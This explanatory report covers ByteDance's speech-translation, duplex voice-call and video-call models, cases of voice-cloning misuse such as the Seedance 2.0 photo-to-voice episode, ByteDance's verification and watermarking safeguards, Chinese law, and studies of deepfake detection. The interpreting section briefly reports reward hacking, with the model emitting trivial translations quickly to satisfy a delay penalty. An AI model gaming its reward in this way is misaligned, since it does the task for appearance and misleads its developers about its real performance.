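The main difficulty is timing, because an interpreter who starts too early may have to guess how the sentence ends, and one who waits too long falls behind. The model receives the audio in short chunks and, after each one, produces some translation or stays silent. The technical report *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025) describes rewards for staying silent until a unit of meaning is complete, translating it promptly and accurately, and keeping the translation from running too long. Another reward penalises delay over the whole passage.

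These rewards can conflict. When the penalty for delay dominated, the model produced trivial translations quickly, another case of reward hacking. The team therefore trained on the step-by-step rewards first and added the whole-passage rewards later. It also penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning cut the delay by more than 20% and improved the translations, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released* (2025).

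Professional interpreters rated the system on recordings of about five minutes each. Its written output scored 74.8 out of 100 for how much of the speaker's meaning it conveyed, compared with 47.3 for the next-best system. Its spoken output scored 66.3 on a measure that also included delay, pace and pronunciation. The first translated words came after 2.53 seconds on average.

In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, university researchers Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026) found longer delays over whole talks. They ran five English talks of about ten minutes each through Volcano Engine's API and compared the time of each translated word with an ideal time, calculated by spreading the translation evenly over the original sentence. The average lag was 5.3 seconds for Chinese, 7.9 for German and 9.4 for Japanese.

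This is consistent with ByteDance's figure, which covers only the first words, because a system can start quickly and then fall behind. Japanese translations usually took longer to speak than the English originals, so the delay accumulated and exceeded 200 seconds near the end of a talk. Chinese translations were usually shorter, and the delay stayed stable.

The same test supports ByteDance's claims about translation quality. Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 had the best quality score in every language pair, but its Japanese speech was poor. Two recognisers each made errors in about 27% of characters when transcribing it, and Xue and colleagues think the synthesis was probably at fault.

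There is less evidence about the quality of the copied voice. *UniSS* (2025), a paper on a rival translation system, grouped Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 with other end-to-end systems and found that their cloned voices often lacked the richness of natural speech. This criticism covered the whole group, so it is unclear how far it applies to ByteDance's model.

### Seeduplex

The first Doubao voice-call model took turns with the user. Many such systems use a detector that treats silence as the end of a turn, which is a problem when the user pauses mid-sentence. If someone says "I'd like to book a table for... let me think", the assistant may answer before hearing the number of people. Waiting longer would avoid this but make every reply slower.

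Seeduplex, its full-duplex replacement, uses the sound and meaning of the conversation to determine whether to start speaking, keep listening or stop. It waits when the user's sentence is unfinished and can reply quickly once a question is complete. It can also ignore a nearby conversation or a navigation announcement in a car.

ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) reports these changes from the earlier model:

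| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Premature replies in complex situations | 40% fewer |
| False replies and false interruptions amid noise | Half as many |
| Delay after the user finishes | About 250 milliseconds shorter |
| Delay in responding to an interruption | About 300 milliseconds shorter |
| Listeners' rating of conversational fluency | 12% higher |

Premature replies and delay both fell, which is notable because a simple silence detector can reduce one only by increasing the other. ByteDance doesn't give the original error rates, so a 40% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of turns to 12%, which users would notice, or from 1% to 0.6%, which they might not.

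The company also ran a large A/B test, giving some app users the new model while others kept the old one. Satisfaction with calls rose by 8.34 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a small panel provides, because it comes from people using the app for their own purposes. Call duration and retention also rose, but those figures are harder to interpret, since people may talk longer because the conversation is better or because the app holds their attention.

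In a separate comparison with conversations between people, Seeduplex handled interruptions slightly better than the human average, but ByteDance Seed acknowledges that "a considerable gap remains" in overall fluency.

### SeedRealtime

Yicai Global reported that SeedRealtime, which adds live video to the call, was available in the Doubao app from its launch. If a user points the camera at a coffee machine and asks "how do I do this?", the model can use the picture to identify what "this" means. It can also use an image to determine which of two similar-sounding words the user said.

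The model can also speak without waiting for a new question. In one of ByteDance's demonstrations, a museum visitor asks to be reminded when a particular bronze appears, and the model speaks when the camera passes it. In another, the user pours whole coffee beans into an espresso machine's filter holder, and the model explains that they need grinding first.

Video makes it harder to judge when to speak, because the picture changes constantly and most changes need no comment. In human evaluations, pacing problems such as cutting the user off or replying to background chatter were half as common with SeedRealtime as with cascaded models. ByteDance doesn't name the cascaded models or say how many people took part. The comparison also leaves out Seeduplex, so it doesn't show whether adding video made the timing of an ordinary voice call better or worse.

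## Voice-cloning misuse and the safeguards ByteDance described

Someone who can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio doesn't need the speaker's cooperation, because many people have already published that much speech in a holiday video, podcast or voicemail greeting.

A fraudster can use a cloned voice to pose as an employee's boss or a parent's child on the phone. A seller can use a clone of a famous doctor's voice to endorse a product without the doctor's knowledge, and a producer can clone a voice actor instead of hiring them. The actor loses the work even if the audience knows the voice is synthetic. Labeling synthetic audio can therefore help against fraud and false endorsements, but performers need control over who may clone their voices.

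### Documented cases

The best-known voice-cloning frauds have no established link to ByteDance. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a finance worker who paid out 25 million US dollars after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, as well as romance, cryptocurrency and phone scams that used cloned voices. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2024) mentions the January 2024 robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told Americans not to vote. Neither paper connects these cases to a ByteDance tool, but this is only weak evidence that ByteDance's tools played no part, since a phone call rarely reveals which software produced the voice.

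Other clones have spread on ByteDance's platforms. In April 2023, an anonymous musician posted "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd, on TikTok. ByteDance announced Seed-Music more than a year later.

In 2021, the Canadian voice actor Bev Standing sued ByteDance, alleging that TikTok's text-to-speech feature used her voice without permission. She had made the recordings for another organisation. The two sides settled that year. The feature predates Seed and was built from hours of her speech, so the case concerned consent rather than cloning from a short clip.

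### A voice from a photograph

The clearest recent case involves Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance model that generates video with sound. In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese tech channel MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face. The model produced a video with a voice nearly identical to his, although he had supplied no recording, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reported that the model also recreated his office.

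The model had most likely learned to associate Pan's face with his voice from videos he had published, since a face gives some clues to a person's age and sex but not to how they pronounce words. The recreated office also supports this explanation. If so, the danger is greatest for people who appear in a lot of public video, and a photo of someone the model had not seen would produce only a plausible guess at their voice. ByteDance has not confirmed how it happened.

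Within days of the test release, the operators of Jimeng, the ByteDance app that offered the model, announced that they would "not allow real-human-like photos or videos to be used as reference subjects". TechNode used the word "suspended" for this change. The announcement restricts what users can upload, but doesn't claim that the model can no longer produce the voice. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) noted that ByteDance had given no reason for the ban.

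The Jimeng and Doubao apps also introduced a live check that requires users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar.

These changes didn't end the complaints. A week later, Hollywood organisations accused ByteDance of using actors' likenesses without permission (Ortutay, 2026, *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*). Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters. ByteDance then promised further safeguards against celebrity deepfakes, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). Some of the disputed clips may predate the photo ban. The complaints concerned likenesses and copyrighted characters in general and did not focus on voices.

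### Checking who owns the voice

ByteDance had described safeguards for its speech and music models well before the Seedance episode. The main ones, in the company's own words, are:

| Source | ByteDance's wording | Misuse it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| *Seed-TTS* | "multi-step verification method for spoken content and speaker timbre" | Cloning people without permission |
| *Seed-TTS* | "multi-level watermarking scheme" | Passing off synthetic speech as real |
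| Seed-Music paper, quoted by Music Business Worldwide | "duplication checks across the generative process" | Probably copying existing music |
| ByteDance's Doubao voice post | "suppress and filter potential unsafe content" | Harmful replies in conversation |

None of these descriptions comes with an error rate.

The first safeguard, enrollment verification, is the most relevant to impersonation. It is meant to ensure that the submitted audio "contains only the voice of authorized users". The Seed-TTS team doesn't explain the steps. Similar services often ask the customer to read a sentence aloud on the spot, then compare that voice with the one in the clip. Someone who only has a recording found online should fail such a test.

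The check's value depends mainly on how often it stops people from cloning somebody else's voice. If it wrongly accepted 1% of 100,000 such attempts (both figures are invented), it would let through 1,000 unauthorised clones. A stricter check would let through fewer but reject more customers submitting their own voices. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell how ByteDance balanced these two risks.

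Strict verification also makes voice cloning harder to use for some of the people who could benefit most. The *Seed-TTS* paper suggests that the technology could help patients with speech impairments. Someone who has already lost their voice may have old recordings but be unable to read a new sentence aloud, so a service would need another way to confirm their consent.

ByteDance applies the check in "related products" rather than in the model, so Seed-TTS itself will try to copy the voice in any clip it receives. In ByteDance's 2024 interview about the system, a team member says the aim is to "replicate any person's voice", and misuse never comes up.

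Verification also works only when a user submits a recording, so features that don't require one need their own controls. Pan's photograph came with no audio to check. ByteDance's interpreting model copies a voice from live speech rather than a separate clip, and the Doubao voice call can imitate well-known characters on request.

Even a perfect check confirms only whose voice it is, not how the clone will be used. A narrator may agree to a clone for one audiobook and later hear it in an advert. Preventing this requires a contract or limits on what the clone may say, and the Seed-TTS paper describes neither.

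### Watermarks and filters

The Seed-TTS team requires watermarks in content created with the related products. It gives two examples, marks in a video's background and marks in the content description. Neither is in the audio itself, so neither warns someone who hears the voice over the phone or in a clip reposted without the original picture and description.

A hidden watermark in the audio itself could stay with the sound. ByteDance's "multi-level" watermarking may include one, but the team doesn't mention it. Detecting such a watermark would require software, so it would help a platform or an investigator more than the person answering the phone.

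Labels may not help listeners much. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings, and varied whether the recordings carried labels about their origin. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. But the experiment was small and tested whether people could hear the difference. A label reading "AI-generated" could still stop someone from sending money, even if the voice sounds real to them.

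Seed-Music adopted a similar verification process and watermarks, and added duplication checks. The passage Music Business Worldwide quoted doesn't explain what the checks compare. If they look for copies of existing songs, they could catch a reproduced melody or recording, but not a new song in a famous singer's voice. Protection against that would still depend on verification.

For the Doubao voice call, ByteDance added safety mechanisms during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. They are meant to apply the same safety rules however a user phrases or speaks a request, and to give the reply a suitable tone. Tone matters because it can turn a harmless sentence such as "I know where you live" into a threat. ByteDance's post doesn't mention impersonation or describe any mark that would identify a recording of the call as synthetic.

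### Withholding part of MegaTTS 3

ByteDance took a different approach with MegaTTS 3, a voice-cloning model it released for download in 2025, by withholding one component. It did so because once people can run a model on their own computers, the developer can no longer check who they are or make them keep a watermark.

ByteDance withheld the parameters of the WaveVAE encoder, citing "security issues" in its model card. The encoder turns a reference clip into a compact description that the model uses to copy the voice. Without it, users can generate speech only in voices for which ByteDance supplies that description. Researchers could submit clips of up to 24 seconds to a request queue, and ByteDance promised to add the descriptions after verifying that the voices were "free from safety issues". ByteDance doesn't define a safety issue in the card or say whether the speaker had to consent.

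Withholding part of the model is a stronger measure than a watermark, because it blocks the cloning of new voices instead of marking the result. It also kept the rest of the model available for research. But outsiders later supplied a substitute for the missing part. ByteDance can't recall files people have already downloaded, so this kind of safeguard mostly delays misuse.

### What Chinese law requires

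China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, extends its rules on a person's portrait to their voice, so a company generally needs consent to use someone's recognisable voice.

In January 2023, regulations on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated media, added a rule that any service letting users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. Enrollment verification, as ByteDance describes it, goes further by checking whether the voice belongs to an authorised person.

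The Beijing Internet Court applied the Civil Code to a synthetic voice in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company. The software company used them to build a text-to-speech product. The court found that the actor's rights covered the synthetic voice because listeners could recognise her from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Owning the copyright in the recordings didn't entitle the media company to license an AI version of her voice. The court awarded her 250,000 yuan (about US$35,000).

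Under the ruling, which did not concern a ByteDance product, a contract that covers a recording doesn't automatically cover a clone of the performer's voice. This matters because performers routinely sign away the rights to their recordings.

Labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025. Providers must add a label that people can notice. For audio, this can be a spoken notice or a distinctive sound pattern at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle, or an on-screen notice around the player. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The rules encourage hidden watermarks in the content itself but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

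A spoken notice improves on the examples in the Seed-TTS paper because it is part of the audio. However, a short excerpt may leave it out, and metadata isn't transmitted over a phone call. Providers may also supply files without the noticeable label at a user's request, as long as the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. The rules forbid malicious removal of labels, but this is unlikely to deter fraudsters, who are already breaking more serious laws.

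These rules apply to cloning services that ByteDance offers to the public in China, regardless of which safeguards it advertises. TechNode's report on Seed TTS 3.0 mentions no consent check or watermark for its voice cloning, but the report is a brief news item, so the omission is only weak evidence that the product lacks them.

### Can people hear the difference?

If a clone reaches someone without a label, the last defence is the listener noticing that the voice is fake. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises a study of clones from a commercial system in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. An earlier study in the survey found no difference in detectability between Mandarin and English, which matters here because ByteDance's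 largest market is China.

Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online game. Players heard one English clip at a time and classified it as real or fake. Half of the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 synthesis and voice-conversion systems. The table compares the results with those of a similar study from 2021.

| Correct answers | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
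| People, fake clips | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| People, real clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detection software | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. This could also make it easier for someone caught on tape to dismiss a real recording as fake.

The average for fake clips also combines very different results. People identified 76.8% of clips from one family of models but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. The 71.2% is not a simple average over the 138 systems, because the game showed convincing systems more often. Apart from a small constant, each system was weighted by the share of players it had fooled, so a system that fooled 40% of players appeared four times as often as one that fooled 10%.

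Unlike a frightened parent getting a scam call, players knew that any clip might be fake, could replay it, and learned the answer after each round. Accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15.

### Can software detect ByteDance's voices?

The detector in Müller and Choong's study did much better than people, but its accuracy fell to 83.7% on speech from language models that generate audio tokens and 84.7% on speech from diffusion models. Seed-TTS combines these two methods, so its output might be harder than average to detect. This is a guess based on its design, because the researchers don't name any ByteDance system among their examples.

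Even 94.5% accuracy would produce many false alarms if clones were rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 calls use a cloned voice, and the detector is right 94.5% of the time on both real and fake speech. It would flag about 95 clones and 545 genuine calls, so only 15% of its warnings would be correct. For human listeners with the accuracy in the table, only 2% would be correct. A bank could use such a warning as a reason to call the customer back, but not as proof of fraud.

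SONAR, a detection benchmark from Li and colleagues, seems to directly test ByteDance's speech. The best detector averaged about 90% accuracy across nine sources of synthetic audio but only 60% on 600 clips labelled "Seed-TTS". The researchers suggest that more realistic speech explains the drop.

A simpler possible explanation is that the clips are human speech. The researchers took them from ByteDance's public test set and describe them as Seed-TTS output. But according to the *Seed-TTS* paper, that set draws on public collections of human speech, and each sample pairs two recordings of the same person.

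If both sets of clips in SONAR's test were human recordings, a score near 50% is to be expected from its detectors. Another detector scored 89% on the same clips, but it may have picked up differences in recording conditions between the two collections.

In a further experiment, whose results fit this explanation, the researchers gave the detectors extra training on up to 100 clips from a single source. Ten clips of OpenAI's synthetic speech raised the best detector's accuracy from 78% to about 97%. With the "Seed-TTS" clips, the gains were smaller and accuracy on other sources fell more noticeably. Training a detector to label human speech as fake could have that effect.

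The 60% result is therefore not good evidence that Seed-TTS evades detection. A reliable test would need speech known to come from a ByteDance model, which researchers can now buy through the company's API.
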